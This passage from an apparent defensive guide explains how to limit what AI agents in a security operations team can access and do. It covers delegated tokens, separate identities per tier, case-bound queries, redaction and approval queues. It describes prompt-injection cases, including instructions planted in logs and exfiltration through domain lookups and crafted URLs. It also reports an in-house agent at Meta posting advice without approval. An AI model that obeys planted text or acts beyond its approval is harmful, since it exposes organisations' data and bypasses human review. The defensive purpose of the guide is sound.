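5. The endpoint tool checks the token's audience, expiry time and scope before it answers. It should log both the analyst and the agent.

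The scopes and lifetimes below are invented, but the field names come from the standard:

| Field | Meaning | Analyst's token | Token issued to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The person whose authority it carries | Junior analyst | Junior analyst |
| `act` | The program acting for that person | None | Read agent |
| `aud` | The audience, or the service meant to accept it | Login service | Endpoint tool |
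| `scope` | The operations it allows | Read cases, read logs, read devices | Read devices |
| `exp` | When it expires | After one hour | After five minutes |

The `act` field distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If the agent submits no actor token, the exchange can only produce an impersonation token, and the endpoint tool will treat the agent as the analyst. Jones and colleagues leave it to the login service whether to issue a token that names both the analyst and the agent, so the team should configure the service to require an actor token.

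The agent should also request a separate token for each service. A single request for several services and scopes covers every scope at every service. The finance case involves four systems, so one token with three scopes would cover 12 combinations, some of which the agent doesn't need. With one token per system for each of the 400 daily alerts, the login service would issue 1,600 tokens a day, or about one every 54 seconds, which is a small load for a service that already signs in 8,000 people.

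The token exchange standard does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. In its delegation example, the new token keeps both of the original scopes and expires almost an hour after the original. Another example uses a token that lasts one minute. If a team installs token exchange but keeps permissive settings, it gets a better log and little extra protection.

Cancelling the junior analyst's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the agent's new one, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them. If the team disables the analyst's account, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, so a five-minute lifetime is safer than an hour-long one. For the same reason, the agent should not receive a refresh token, which would let it obtain new access tokens after the analyst's token had expired.

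### Temporary elevation

The read agent needs its permissions all day, but the organisation isolates only 60 workstations a quarter, so permission to isolate them can be temporary. With temporary elevation, an agent receives an extra permission for one job and loses it automatically afterwards. Microsoft advises keeping the agent's identity permanent, which makes the account easier to manage, and putting the time limit on the role, token or approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and requiring the agent to prove its identity again before every privileged call.

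If each isolation requires ten minutes of elevated access, the permission is active for ten of the roughly 2,184 hours in a quarter. Someone who stole the agent's credentials at a random moment would therefore have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it active. The time limit protects much less against an attacker who controls the agent itself, because the agent can request elevation or wait until someone grants it, and ten minutes is enough to isolate a great many machines. Each elevation should therefore cover one named workstation, and the agent must not be able to approve its own request.

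The team must also be able to withdraw access in an emergency. Microsoft recommends creating and rehearsing a shutdown procedure that invalidates both the agent's credentials and its tokens. Each service should also recheck the agent's rights on every call, so that the withdrawal takes effect at once.

### One identity per tier and workflow

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest an Orchestrator role in addition to the Reader and Actuator roles, and they want delegations between the roles to expire. In a security team, the Orchestrator would assign work and would not need permission to read email or isolate a laptop.

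Dividing identities by workflow limits the damage further. Microsoft warns that an agent with access to email, files, tickets and code may look harmless in each system, yet it can combine the data and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. An agent that investigates a suspicious program on a laptop has no need to read email. The invented organisation could start with six identities:

| Identity | Tier | Access |
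|---|---|---|
| Phishing reader | Read | Reported emails, mail logs and sign-in logs |
| Account reader | Read | Sign-in logs, accounts, roles and login methods |
| Endpoint reader | Read | Device records and running programs |
| Case writer | Recommendation | Adding proposals through a service that accepts only summaries and comments |
| Account responder | Execution | Disabling ordinary users' accounts |
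| Workstation responder | Execution | Isolating and releasing workstations |

Separate accounts don't help if one program holds the credentials for all six, because a hijacked run could use any of them. The program that reads the phishing email should hold only the phishing reader's credentials. The execution credentials belong with the execution broker, a service outside the model. Agents should not share secrets either, because the team would then have to replace the secret everywhere to revoke one agent's access.

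Six accounts take more work to maintain than one because each needs a named owner, a stated purpose and regular reviews. The agencies advise keeping a trusted registry of agents, comparing it periodically with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. A small team could begin with one identity per tier and divide the readers later. Separating reading from execution comes first because the readers are the ones exposed to text that attackers write.

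### Agents that call other agents

The separation fails if the workstation responder obeys every request from the phishing reader. The phishing reader can then in effect isolate workstations, and so can anyone whose email gets it to make that request. The agencies warn that when one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the trusted agent can spread. They would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and would prohibit unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

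Extending the overlap rule along the chain gives E = U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' rights. For the phishing reader and the workstation responder, E contains no right to isolate anything, because the reader has none. A direct request from the reader should fail, but applying the formula to every case would also stop the responder from isolating the laptop after an analyst had agreed.

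To get around this, the reader should send a proposal that carries no authority. An analyst who may isolate workstations approves it, and the responder then takes only actions that both she and it are permitted to take. The reader's rights no longer affect what the responder may do, because the authority comes from the analyst.

Token exchange can record a chain of agents by nesting `act` fields, but Jones and colleagues forbid services to use earlier actors in access decisions. An endpoint tool that follows the standard could log that the phishing reader began the chain, but couldn't refuse the request for that reason. The login service has to refuse earlier, when the responder submits the reader's token and the reader is still the current actor.

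Two proposals from 2026 would fill some of these gaps. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes OAuth. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format for tokens that agents use on behalf of people. The format would separately identify the registered application, the person who granted the authority and the program using it, and would specify what kind of entity that program is. The draft also covers tokens tied to a particular sender, whereas anyone who copies an ordinary bearer token can use it.

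Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) focus on longer chains in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They argue that the existing standard lacks common rules for preserving and validating the path from one agent to the next, and they define six formats that disclose different amounts of the path. McGuinness's draft expires on 1 November 2026 and theirs on 17 December, so a team should not yet build its controls around either.

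Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. Its authorisation rules build on OAuth and cover the connection between the agent and a tool server. The tool server also needs a credential for the security product behind it. If it uses one powerful account for every caller, the product can't distinguish the junior analyst from the senior one, and the overlap rule fails at the last step. Before connecting a tool server, the team should find out which credential it presents to the product. Ideally, the server exchanges the caller's token for a narrower one.

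### How products set up agent accounts

When a customer gives Microsoft's triage agent a new identity, the set-up wizard offers existing roles that have the permissions the agent needs, or creates a new one. Creating a new role is safer because an existing role may include other permissions. If the customer connects an existing user account instead, they can't use Privileged Identity Management, Microsoft's tool for granting roles for a limited time, because it doesn't support long-running background work. Microsoft recommends a distant expiry date for the account because the agent stops working if its authentication lapses, but this leaves the account with permanent access.

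The permissions depend on which alerts the agent handles. Microsoft explains the purpose of each in its documentation for phishing alerts:

| Permission | Phishing alerts | Identity and cloud alerts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Copilot (read) | Yes | Yes | Use Microsoft's AI security features |
| Security data basics (read) | Yes | Yes | See alerts and incidents |
| Alerts (manage) | Yes | Yes | Classify alerts and monitor their status |
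| Email metadata (read) | Yes | No | See details such as sender and recipient |
| Email content (read) | Yes | No | Read the reported messages |

A single agent that handles all these alerts keeps its access to email while it examines a cloud alert that may contain an attacker's commands. None of the five permissions is for disabling accounts or isolating devices. But even the shorter list crosses a tier boundary, because Alerts (manage) lets the identity that reads attackers' text also resolve alerts.

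Customers have less choice with agents that other companies build for Security Copilot. Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* instructs them to assign an existing user account and sign in. If such an agent uses data from Microsoft products such as Defender or Intune, a Global Administrator, one of the most powerful roles in the organisation, must first approve its permissions. The administrator can reject excessive access, but approval doesn't give the agent its own identity, so here too the customer should use a dedicated account with minimal rights.

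Palo Alto Networks takes a different approach in Cortex XSIAM, its platform for security operations. It sets permissions for its AI assistant on the role of the person who uses it. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Agentic Assistant Agents* lists viewing rights as required for four areas and "strongly recommends" editing rights as well:

| Area | Why the user needs viewing rights | What editing rights add |
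|---|---|---|
| Cases and issues | Conversations with agents refer to them | Agents can change a case's status and assign analysts |
| Threat intelligence | Agents look up suspicious addresses and files | Agents can create and change threat records |
| Query centre | Agents write and run searches | Agents run searches on behalf of users |
| Scripts and playbooks | Agents suggest and refer to playbooks | Users can create scripts and register them as agent actions |

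Tying the agent's permissions to the user's role should stop a junior analyst from using the agent to see anything he isn't allowed to see. But the recommended editing rights take the agent beyond the read tier, because an agent that can change a case's status may be able to close the case. The invented organisation should start by giving the agent only viewing rights and have analysts change case statuses themselves.

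Two other permissions in the product let users change what agents can do. Manage Actions lets a user register scripts for agents to run, and Agents Admin lets a user edit every agent in the organisation, including the built-in ones. Palo Alto Networks suggests that security engineers manage actions and build agents, while ordinary analysts and threat hunters only use them. The organisation should follow that division and make sure that no agent works on behalf of a user who holds either permission, because a hijacked agent might otherwise be able to give itself new tools.

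## Building the read tier

The invented organisation's three reader identities can't disable an account or isolate a laptop, even if an attacker gets them to try, but they can still copy data. A permission such as AuditLog.Read.All isn't limited to one case, so while the account reader investigates one finance employee, it could search the sign-ins of all 8,000 staff. An intruder may be able to use what it finds to break in somewhere else.

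### Secrets in case files

Investigators collect whatever might explain an incident, including credentials that still work. A script attached to a case may contain the password it runs with. A recording of a browser session may contain a session token, which a website accepts as proof that somebody has already signed in. A thief who copies the token may not need the password or the second login factor. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) note in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* that logs routinely contain credentials, internal network addresses and users' personal data. Their response pipeline for security teams gives the model only a redacted excerpt of each log.

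Identity data rarely contains passwords, but a criminal can use it to work out whom to impersonate and whom to call. Thefts from two customer support systems show how useful identity data and case data are to criminals. People paste whatever might help solve the problem into support cases, just as they do with security cases.

### The theft from Okta's support system

Okta sells sign-in systems that other companies use for their staff. To reproduce a fault, its support engineers ask customers to upload HAR files, which record browser activity. Okta (2023) warned that these files can contain session tokens. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to support files belonging to 134 customers. The intruder used tokens from the files to take over the Okta sessions of five of those customers, according to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury,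 2023).

The intruder signed in with a service account whose password an employee had saved in a personal Google account. The service account had permission to view and update support cases, and tokens in the attached files gave the intruder a way into other companies. No AI agent was involved, but a security agent with permission to open case attachments would have the same access.

Okta's investigators also missed the downloads for 14 days. They were looking at access to cases, but the intruder used the system's Files tab, which produced a different type of log entry from opening a file within a case. They found the downloads only after BeyondTrust, a customer, gave them a suspicious IP address. Before a team gives an agent read access, it should open a test file by every available route and check that its monitoring detects each one.

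Weeks later, Okta discovered that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. Okta warned in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that these people faced a higher risk of phishing, since many were administrators at its customers. The investigators had underestimated the theft because they had rerun the report with its standard filters, which the intruder had removed. They noticed the mistake when their download was not the same size as the intruder's.

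### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to services such as Salesforce, where many of those companies keep customer records and support cases. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for these connections, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. In August they used the tokens to export data directly, without tricking the chat agent or relying on it to make an error. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

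Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) assess in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the thieves searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services. They also queried user records, including names, job titles and phone numbers.

Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company, published a detailed timeline of how an intruder copied its support cases. On 14 August, the intruder spent hours studying the company's support process and looked up how much data the system would let a program request. Three days later, the intruder used a single export job to copy the text of the cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare first learned of the problem on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

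Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but when it searched the stolen text, it found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that two other security companies, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, also had plain-text case content exposed, and that Palo Alto Networks' content may have included credentials. The thief at Cloudflare took no attachments, but the tokens stolen from Okta were in attached files, so a security team should expect secrets in both case text and attachments. It should also ask why any integration needs to export every case at once. A website chat agent hardly needs to, and neither does an agent that works on one alert at a time.

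### How attackers' text reaches the agent

In the finance case, the criminal wrote the email's subject line and the sender's display name, and the mail log recorded both. A detection rule may copy the subject into the alert's title, so the agent can read the criminal's words before it runs any queries. It then opens the message and reads the rest. If the agent quotes any of this in its summary, the text enters the case. Another agent checking past investigations of the same sender may find it there months later, when it looks like the security team's own notes.

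Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) documents this in a real product, Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps Google's cloud customers understand their logs. Tenable's researchers sent a web request with instructions in the field where a browser normally identifies itself, and the service logged it. When a user asked the assistant about the logs, the planted text shaped the answer and could add a phishing link to it. The user would have had to expand the log entry's details to see where the link came from. Google's fix was to stop turning addresses in these summaries into clickable links. That removed the easiest way to exploit the flaw, but it didn't stop the model from following instructions in a log.

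Summaries seem to be especially easy to distort. Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, without tools on artificial logs containing planted text. Averaged over all tasks, the planted text succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence. When the task was to summarise a log and the planted text imitated the surrounding formatting, it succeeded 96% of the time without defences and 38% with the same defence. Most of these summaries left out the attack or played it down without calling the log harmless, which an analyst would find hard to notice without reading the log.

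Newer models resist better, though unevenly. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, planted commands in cloud logs and gave eight models tools that appeared to run commands but only recorded them. When the models were told they could investigate and fix problems, the share of trials in which they issued the planted command word for word ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When they were told only to report, seven of the eight stayed below 2%, but Llama still complied in 30%. Recognising an attack didn't always stop it. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the planted text in 80% of trials but issued the command in 8.8%.

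Some teams put a filter in front of the model to catch hostile text, with widely varying results. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although they recognised the same texts outside the logs. Koutidis and colleagues raised detection from 25% to 94.5% by having a model screen each input before the main model saw it. Their test set was mostly published attack prompts wrapped in log lines, while many of Shah's texts imitated ordinary repair instructions, which is probably a harder and more realistic test.

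Screening also raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on the one computer Koutidis and colleagues used. At that rate, the invented organisation's 6,000 daily queries would take such a machine 23.6 hours. Screening is worth having where the delay is tolerable, but designers should limit what the agent can read on the assumption that some hostile text gets through.

### Tying each query to its case

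The most valuable limit is to let the agent query only the users, devices and period that its case concerns. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of an agent without such a limit, a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's. Security products often can't enforce the limit themselves, so the organisation needs a query service between the agent and its tools. The agent sends the service a case number and a query. The service looks up the users, devices and period for that case, adds them to the query as conditions, and runs it with a credential that the agent never sees. Okta's filters can be removed, which is a good reason to add the conditions in the service, where the agent can't drop them.

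An attacker must not be able to decide who belongs to the case. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which proposes a system for investigating cloud intrusions, separates log fields that the cloud provider generates from those the client supplies. Ordinary software shortens the client's fields, neutralises special characters in them and marks them as data before they reach the model. The query service can use the same division. If the mail server records that an employee received the message, she belongs to the case, but a name in the body of the message should not add anyone. Usernames in failed sign-ins are unreliable too, because an attacker could type the chief executive's username to bring her account into the agent's view.

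This limit restricts investigations more than any of the others. An intruder who stole the finance employee's password may also have tried colleagues who never received the email, and a search restricted to recipients would miss them. The service can allow one exception, a search of all sign-ins from an exact internet address that returns only account names, times and whether each attempt succeeded. It could automatically add accounts with a successful sign-in to the case and leave the rest to an analyst. If the address belongs to a shared network with thousands of users, the search should return only a count. An intruder who moves slowly may have got in before the search period begins, so analysts need an easy way to extend it.

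An empty result can also mislead the agent. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of organising an agent's work on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents had to fetch their own evidence from a log platform. One common design, which chooses each query after seeing the last result, dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches returned nothing and 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Across all five designs, 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts followed investigations that found no records. This association doesn't prove that the empty results caused the errors, since some alerts may have been harder to investigate, but it suggests that a tight limit could hide evidence and lead the agent to dismiss a real attack.

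The query service should therefore distinguish between "no records in the permitted range" and "outside the permitted range", and the agent shouldn't treat either as proof that an alert is harmless. Tsegai and colleagues built another design, in which a separate agent challenges the proposed verdict and an alert can be dismissed only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. It missed 3.1% of the attacks, compared with at least 40.4% for the other designs, but sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, which would be about 74 a day for the invented organisation. The improvement may be smaller elsewhere because the researchers developed the design from failures on the same alerts, nearly all the attack alerts came from scans of websites, and the main tests used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

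### Filtering and redacting the results

Next, the service should remove records that the requester isn't allowed to see. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend doing this before the results reach the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* covers their guidance. Once the model has read a record, an instruction not to reveal it is weak protection, because a later instruction may override the first. The filter applies the overlap rule to individual records.

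The drawback is that two analysts can get different answers to the same question, and the junior one may not know that his is incomplete. If the service noted that it had withheld three records, he would know to ask a colleague. But in an investigation of a staff member, even that note would reveal that something exists. The service could show the note for ordinary cases and hide it for restricted ones, whose owners would then have to check for related alerts themselves.

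The remaining data still contains secrets. Cloudflare searched its stolen cases for them by matching known formats and measuring entropy, or how random a string looks. Keys that begin with fixed letters are easy to match, and long random tokens have high entropy. A password made of a pet's name and a year may evade both methods. The service can replace each secret it finds with a label and a fingerprint computed with a key that the agent doesn't have. If the same session token appears in sign-ins from two countries, the agent can detect the reuse from the matching fingerprints without seeing the token.

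Redaction can also hide evidence. Malicious file hashes and encoded malware look as random as passwords, so the service may redact them by mistake. It should leave hashes in fields meant for them, and let an analyst open the original when a redaction seems to hide something important. Secrets in old cases need a separate clean-up, because removing a live token from the agent's view still leaves it in the case for everybody else. The team should also revoke the token, as Okta did with the tokens in its stolen files.

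Personal fields are easier to handle, because the service can list the ones each workflow needs and drop the others. The finance case requires the employee's department, her permission to approve payments and the time someone added a new phone, but not her salary or home address. Occasionally a dropped field would matter. Her leave records, for example, might show that she was on holiday in the country where the odd sign-in took place. The service could answer yes or no when the agent asks whether she was on leave there, instead of giving it access to her personnel file.

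### Query templates and caps

A template is a fixed query with a few blanks, such as "sign-ins by a user in this case between two times". With free search, the model writes the whole query, so it may combine tables or request fields that nobody intended it to see. Templates let the service check the value in each blank against a list or a format. They also make unusual activity easier to spot, because the log contains a small number of known queries.

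The experiment by Tsegai and colleagues offers some evidence that agents can still investigate effectively with templates. Every agent had the same four search operations and a list of machines. The five ordinary designs did poorly, but the design with a separate challenger caught 96.9% of attacks. Templates will do worse against an unfamiliar attack that requires a query nobody has written, so analysts should keep free search for themselves. The team should also review the agent's refused queries every month to see which new template would have helped.

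Caps limit what a hijacked agent can collect through permitted queries. Suppose the agent can run 15 queries per alert, each returning up to 100 rows, or 1,500 rows in total. If the organisation keeps 14.4 million sign-in records, copying them all would take at least 9,600 investigations, or 24 days of the agent's entire workload. The thief at Cloudflare checked the system's limits before exporting anything, so a cap should be close to what one case needs and well below what the platform can handle. The service also needs to limit the total size of the results, since one row can hold a long email, and the agent must not be able to open new cases to get more queries.

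A cap on rows hurts most in a large attack. If someone tries a common password on all 8,000 accounts, 100 rows would show 1.25% of them and might leave out the one account where it worked. The service should return totals along with the rows and list successful sign-ins first. A limit on the number of queries may matter less. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, the best of the five ordinary designs allowed at most three tool calls and the worst allowed ten. The agents used fewer calls on average than they were allowed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent runs out.

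### Closing the routes out

An attacker whose hostile text gets past these limits can still try to make the agent send them the results. The agent could do this by email or file upload, but also through a domain lookup. To find the server behind a web address, a computer sends the domain name to the name server responsible for it. If the attacker runs that name server and the agent can choose the name, the agent can put stolen data in front of the attacker's domain, and the attacker will receive it as part of the lookup. A request to open a web page can carry even more data.

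SiliconANGLE (2025) described such a flaw in Gemini's browsing tool, also found by Tenable's researchers. Text from an attacker could make Gemini put private data into a web address on the attacker's server and then request that address. The tool made the request in the background, so the user saw nothing unusual. Tenable has published a video demonstration.

The reader agents should run on machines that can't reach the internet, apart from a connection to the model if another company hosts it. A separate lookup service can check addresses and file hashes against downloaded lists of known threats. It should accept only values that ordinary software copied from the original alert, so the agent can't put data in a made-up address. Summaries should appear as plain text, because an image can load from an attacker's server when an analyst opens the case, and a link can carry data out when the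 analyst clicks it.

Downloaded lists are less current than live services. A domain that a criminal registered an hour ago won't be on them, and the agent can't open the fake sign-in page from the finance case to see which company it imitates. The team can keep an isolated machine for analysts to open suspicious pages on, but alerts that arrive at night will have to wait for an analyst. A hosted model is a further exception, since the company that runs it receives every query result. That company isn't the attacker, but the organisation has to trust it with the data or run a model on its own machines. Koutidis and colleagues ran a fairly small model locally in their tests.

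### The three-capability rule

Rittenhouse and Johnson's guidance includes a simple design rule that no single component should have all three of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. With all three, an attacker could put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the sensitive data.

An enrichment agent acquires all three just by doing its job. In the finance case, it reads the criminal's email, checks the employee's permissions and looks up the link, which requires outside communication. Outside communication is usually the easiest of the three to remove, since the agent would be useless here if it couldn't read email or identity data.

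| Component | Sensitive data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that does all the enrichment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phishing reader | Yes | Yes | No |
| Account reader | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lookup service | No | Yes | Yes |

The account reader counts as exposed because sign-in logs contain usernames that attackers typed. The lookup service has no access to case data, and it shouldn't contain a language model, since comparing an address with a list doesn't require one.

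A team can apply the rule to each agent and still lose data. If the phishing reader is allowed to send any text to the lookup service, the two together have all three capabilities. The data passed between them has to be restricted as tightly as their permissions, which is why the service takes its addresses from the alert. The phishing reader's summaries are also untrusted content for every agent that later reads the case, so the case system should mark them as untrusted and keep them separate from analysts' notes.

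Help Net Security says that keeping the three capabilities apart removes most of the risk. That is plausible for data theft, but separation doesn't prevent distorted summaries. An agent that reads phishing messages can still leave the attack out of its report, even if it can't communicate externally.

### The phishing case with and without limits

The finance case shows how much these limits reduce what the agent can reach. Assume the organisation keeps 90 days of searchable data, each employee receives 50 emails and generates 20 sign-in records a day, and the team opens one case per alert. The phishing email reached 20 employees, each with one laptop, and five past cases mention its sender. The case-bound view shows seven days of sign-ins by those 20 people, but only the copies of the phishing email from their mailboxes.

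| Records | Organisation-wide search | Case-bound view |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 36,000,000 | 20 |
| Sign-in records | 14,400,000 | 2,800 |
| Accounts | 8,000 | 20 |
| Devices | 9,000 | 20 |
| Past cases | 36,000 | 5 |
| Total | 50,453,000 | 2,865 |

The case-bound view contains about one record in 17,600. The total counts a stolen password and a routine sign-in equally, so it measures how much the agent can read but is a poor measure of potential harm. However, access to sensitive records falls the most. The agent can open 20 copies of one email instead of everybody's correspondence, and five old cases instead of 36,000 that may contain credentials.

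Limiting which employees the view covers matters more than limiting the period. Including 90 days of sign-ins for the same 20 employees would raise the total to 36,065. Including every employee's emails and sign-ins for seven days would bring those two rows alone to 3.92 million. A team worried about missing a slow intruder can therefore extend the period at fairly little risk.

The view would miss some things an analyst needs to know, such as any false invoices the intruder sent from the employee's mailbox. Opening the emails she received that week would add about 350 records, and her sent mail would probably add fewer, so an analyst could approve both for this one mailbox. The exact search for the intruder's internet address might also find successful sign-ins to other accounts. For each account the service added, the view would gain one account record, one laptop and 140 sign-ins. Even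 if the intruder had got into 50 more accounts, the view would grow to fewer than 10,000 records, or about 0.02% of what the organisation-wide search can reach.

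## Building the recommendation tier and the approval step

In the finance case, the case writer uses the readers' findings to propose a verdict and actions to an analyst. This protects the organisation only if the analyst can check a proposal in a few minutes and the system then does exactly what she approved.

### What a usable recommendation contains

"Isolate the affected laptop" is a poor recommendation, because the analyst would still have to find out which laptop it means, what the evidence is and what the employee would lose. In the finance case, a usable version might look like this:

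| Field | Proposal | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Action and target | Fully isolate one laptop, listed by its device identifier, owner and type | The agent picks the device, and software adds the owner and type from the directory |
| Evidence | An unfamiliar program started on the laptop soon after the odd sign-in, with a link to each record | The agent |
| Evidence against | No list of known malware contains the program, and it has not contacted the intruder's address | A second agent run |
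| Side effects | The employee can't reach email or the payment system | Software, from a catalogue of actions |
| How to undo it | Release the laptop with the same permission, which may fail behind a full VPN tunnel | Software, from the same catalogue |
| Expiry | 30 minutes after submission | Software |

Ordinary software should fill in as many fields as possible, because a misled agent could describe a payment server as a spare laptop with no users. It can also follow each evidence link to check that the record exists and contains the value the agent quoted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring agents to show where the key parts of a response came from. The analyst still has to read each record, because a working link doesn't prove that the record supports the conclusion.

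The evidence against a proposal shouldn't come from the run that produced it. Tsegai and colleagues tested two designs in which the model reviewed its own verdict. In one, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong. In the other, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In their own design, the agent that challenges the verdict can't see the reasoning behind it, and a third agent decides. The third agent overturned 31 of 1,247 proposed verdicts and was right every time. All 31 were false alarms, so this result doesn't show that the method catches attacks that were first judged harmless.

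In a smaller test of 300 alerts, accuracy fell clearly when the researchers removed the deciding agent. Removing the challenger made no statistically clear difference to accuracy and cut the text the models processed by more than half. In the recommendation tier an analyst makes the decision, so the challenger only gives her something to consider. The invented organisation could try the challenger for a few months and drop it if it never changes an analyst's mind.

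The proposal should leave out the agent's confidence, because an analyst who sees a high figure first might not read as far as the evidence against the verdict. In one of the 31 overturned verdicts, the agent was 95% confident that seven sign-ins to one mailbox within three minutes were an attack. The challenger pointed out that all seven had succeeded and had come from one internal address, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting.

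A proposal needs an expiry time because the facts can change. If the support desk wipes a laptop and gives it to a new employee, approving a week-old proposal to isolate it would cut off the wrong person. Expiry should never count as consent or refusal. An expired proposal goes back to the agent, which has to check the evidence again before resubmitting it.

### A queue with no other powers

The case writer's account should be able to add proposals to a queue and do nothing else. It can't change a case's status, severity or owner, and it has no credentials for the response system. It can't edit a proposal after submitting it, since an analyst might be reading the old version. If the agent finds new evidence, it submits a new proposal that replaces the first.

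Microsoft's triage agent has more power than this. It assigns the alert to itself, tags the incident and sets the classification and status. *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, says that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms and that the agent resolves these automatically. Analysts therefore don't see these verdicts unless they look for them. For remediation, another Defender feature takes the agent's verdict, searches for similar threats and suggests actions that analysts must approve.

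That second feature illustrates a risk for any team that builds its own queue, because other software may already react to tags, comments or verdicts. If a playbook closes every case tagged "benign", an agent that adds the tag as a proposal would close the case without approval. Before switching the queue on, the team should search its automation for such triggers and test the queue with a dummy case.

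A hijacked agent could also hide one important proposal among hundreds of trivial ones. The organisation expects 30 proposed actions a day, so the queue should alert a supervisor if it receives 60 by noon. It shouldn't reject everything above a limit, because the attacker could then use up the day's allowance and block the real proposals. Grouping proposals by case would keep a flood from one case separate from the proposals for other cases.

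### How advice alone does harm

Suppose the agent proposes "benign" for 320 of the organisation's 400 daily alerts. None of the 320 closes automatically, but the analysts will read the other 80 first and, by the end of the shift, will be accepting the 320 in batches. If one of those alerts is a real attack, the attacker has already had several hours, and the analysts may never read the alert properly, even though the agent had no permission to close it.

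The team can have analysts judge a random sample of these alerts before they see the agent's verdict. If they take 20 of the 320, any particular attack has a one in 16 chance of being in the sample. Sampling shows how often the agent is wrong, but it will rarely catch an attack in time. To catch more attacks, the team should also have analysts read the alerts where a missed attack would do the most harm, whatever the agent proposes. They could sensibly start with alerts about people who can approve payments.

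Confident advice can also persuade someone to do something harmful. In March 2026, The Information reported on an incident at Meta, using internal communications and an incident report. An engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee followed the advice, and for over two hours engineers could see large amounts of data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It confirmed the incident to The Information but said that "no user data was mishandled".

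The Information called the agent "rogue", and it did post without approval, but the post exposed no data until a person acted on it, using permissions that the agent didn't need to have. A proposal queue would have stopped the agent from publishing to the whole forum, but the engineer could still have read the same bad advice in private and passed it on. Changes to access rights therefore need a second check, wherever the idea came from.

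### How accurate the proposals are likely to be

Published tests give a rough idea of how often an agent's proposals will be wrong, but they cover different jobs. Tsegai and colleagues tested only triage. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) set tasks at the level of a junior analyst, some sorting real alerts from false ones and others answering questions about files from an incident. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) gave agents an alert from a known attack and had them query a database to find one further fact, such as an account's identifier. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) asked multiple-choice questions about malware and threat reports, with no searching.

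| Test | Sample | Models | Result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues | 1,247 alerts from one simulated attack and normal activity | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Five common designs missed 40.4% to 70.2% of attack alerts, and the researchers' own design missed 3.1% | Two universities and a Google researcher |
| Jajodia and colleagues | 135 alerts, plus 229 questions on 25 incidents | 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025) | The newest models did much better than older ones but left "a lot of room for improvement" | A university and Canada's defence research agency |
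| Wu and colleagues | 589 questions on eight simulated attacks | 19 models up to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Best average score 0.606 out of 1, with partial credit | Mostly Microsoft, with university researchers |
| Deason and colleagues | 609 malware questions and 588 on threat reports | Models older than Claude 4 and GPT-5 | 23% to 34% right on malware, and 43% to 53% on threat reports | Meta and CrowdStrike |

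The lowest scores come from the strictest marking and the oldest models. In the malware test by Deason and colleagues, a question could have up to ten correct options, and a model scored only if it chose all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing would have scored 0.63%. The researchers warn against using the scores to predict accuracy in a real security team. The test is more useful for comparing models. Surprisingly, models that reason at length before answering gained much less from doing so in this test than they do in mathematics or coding.

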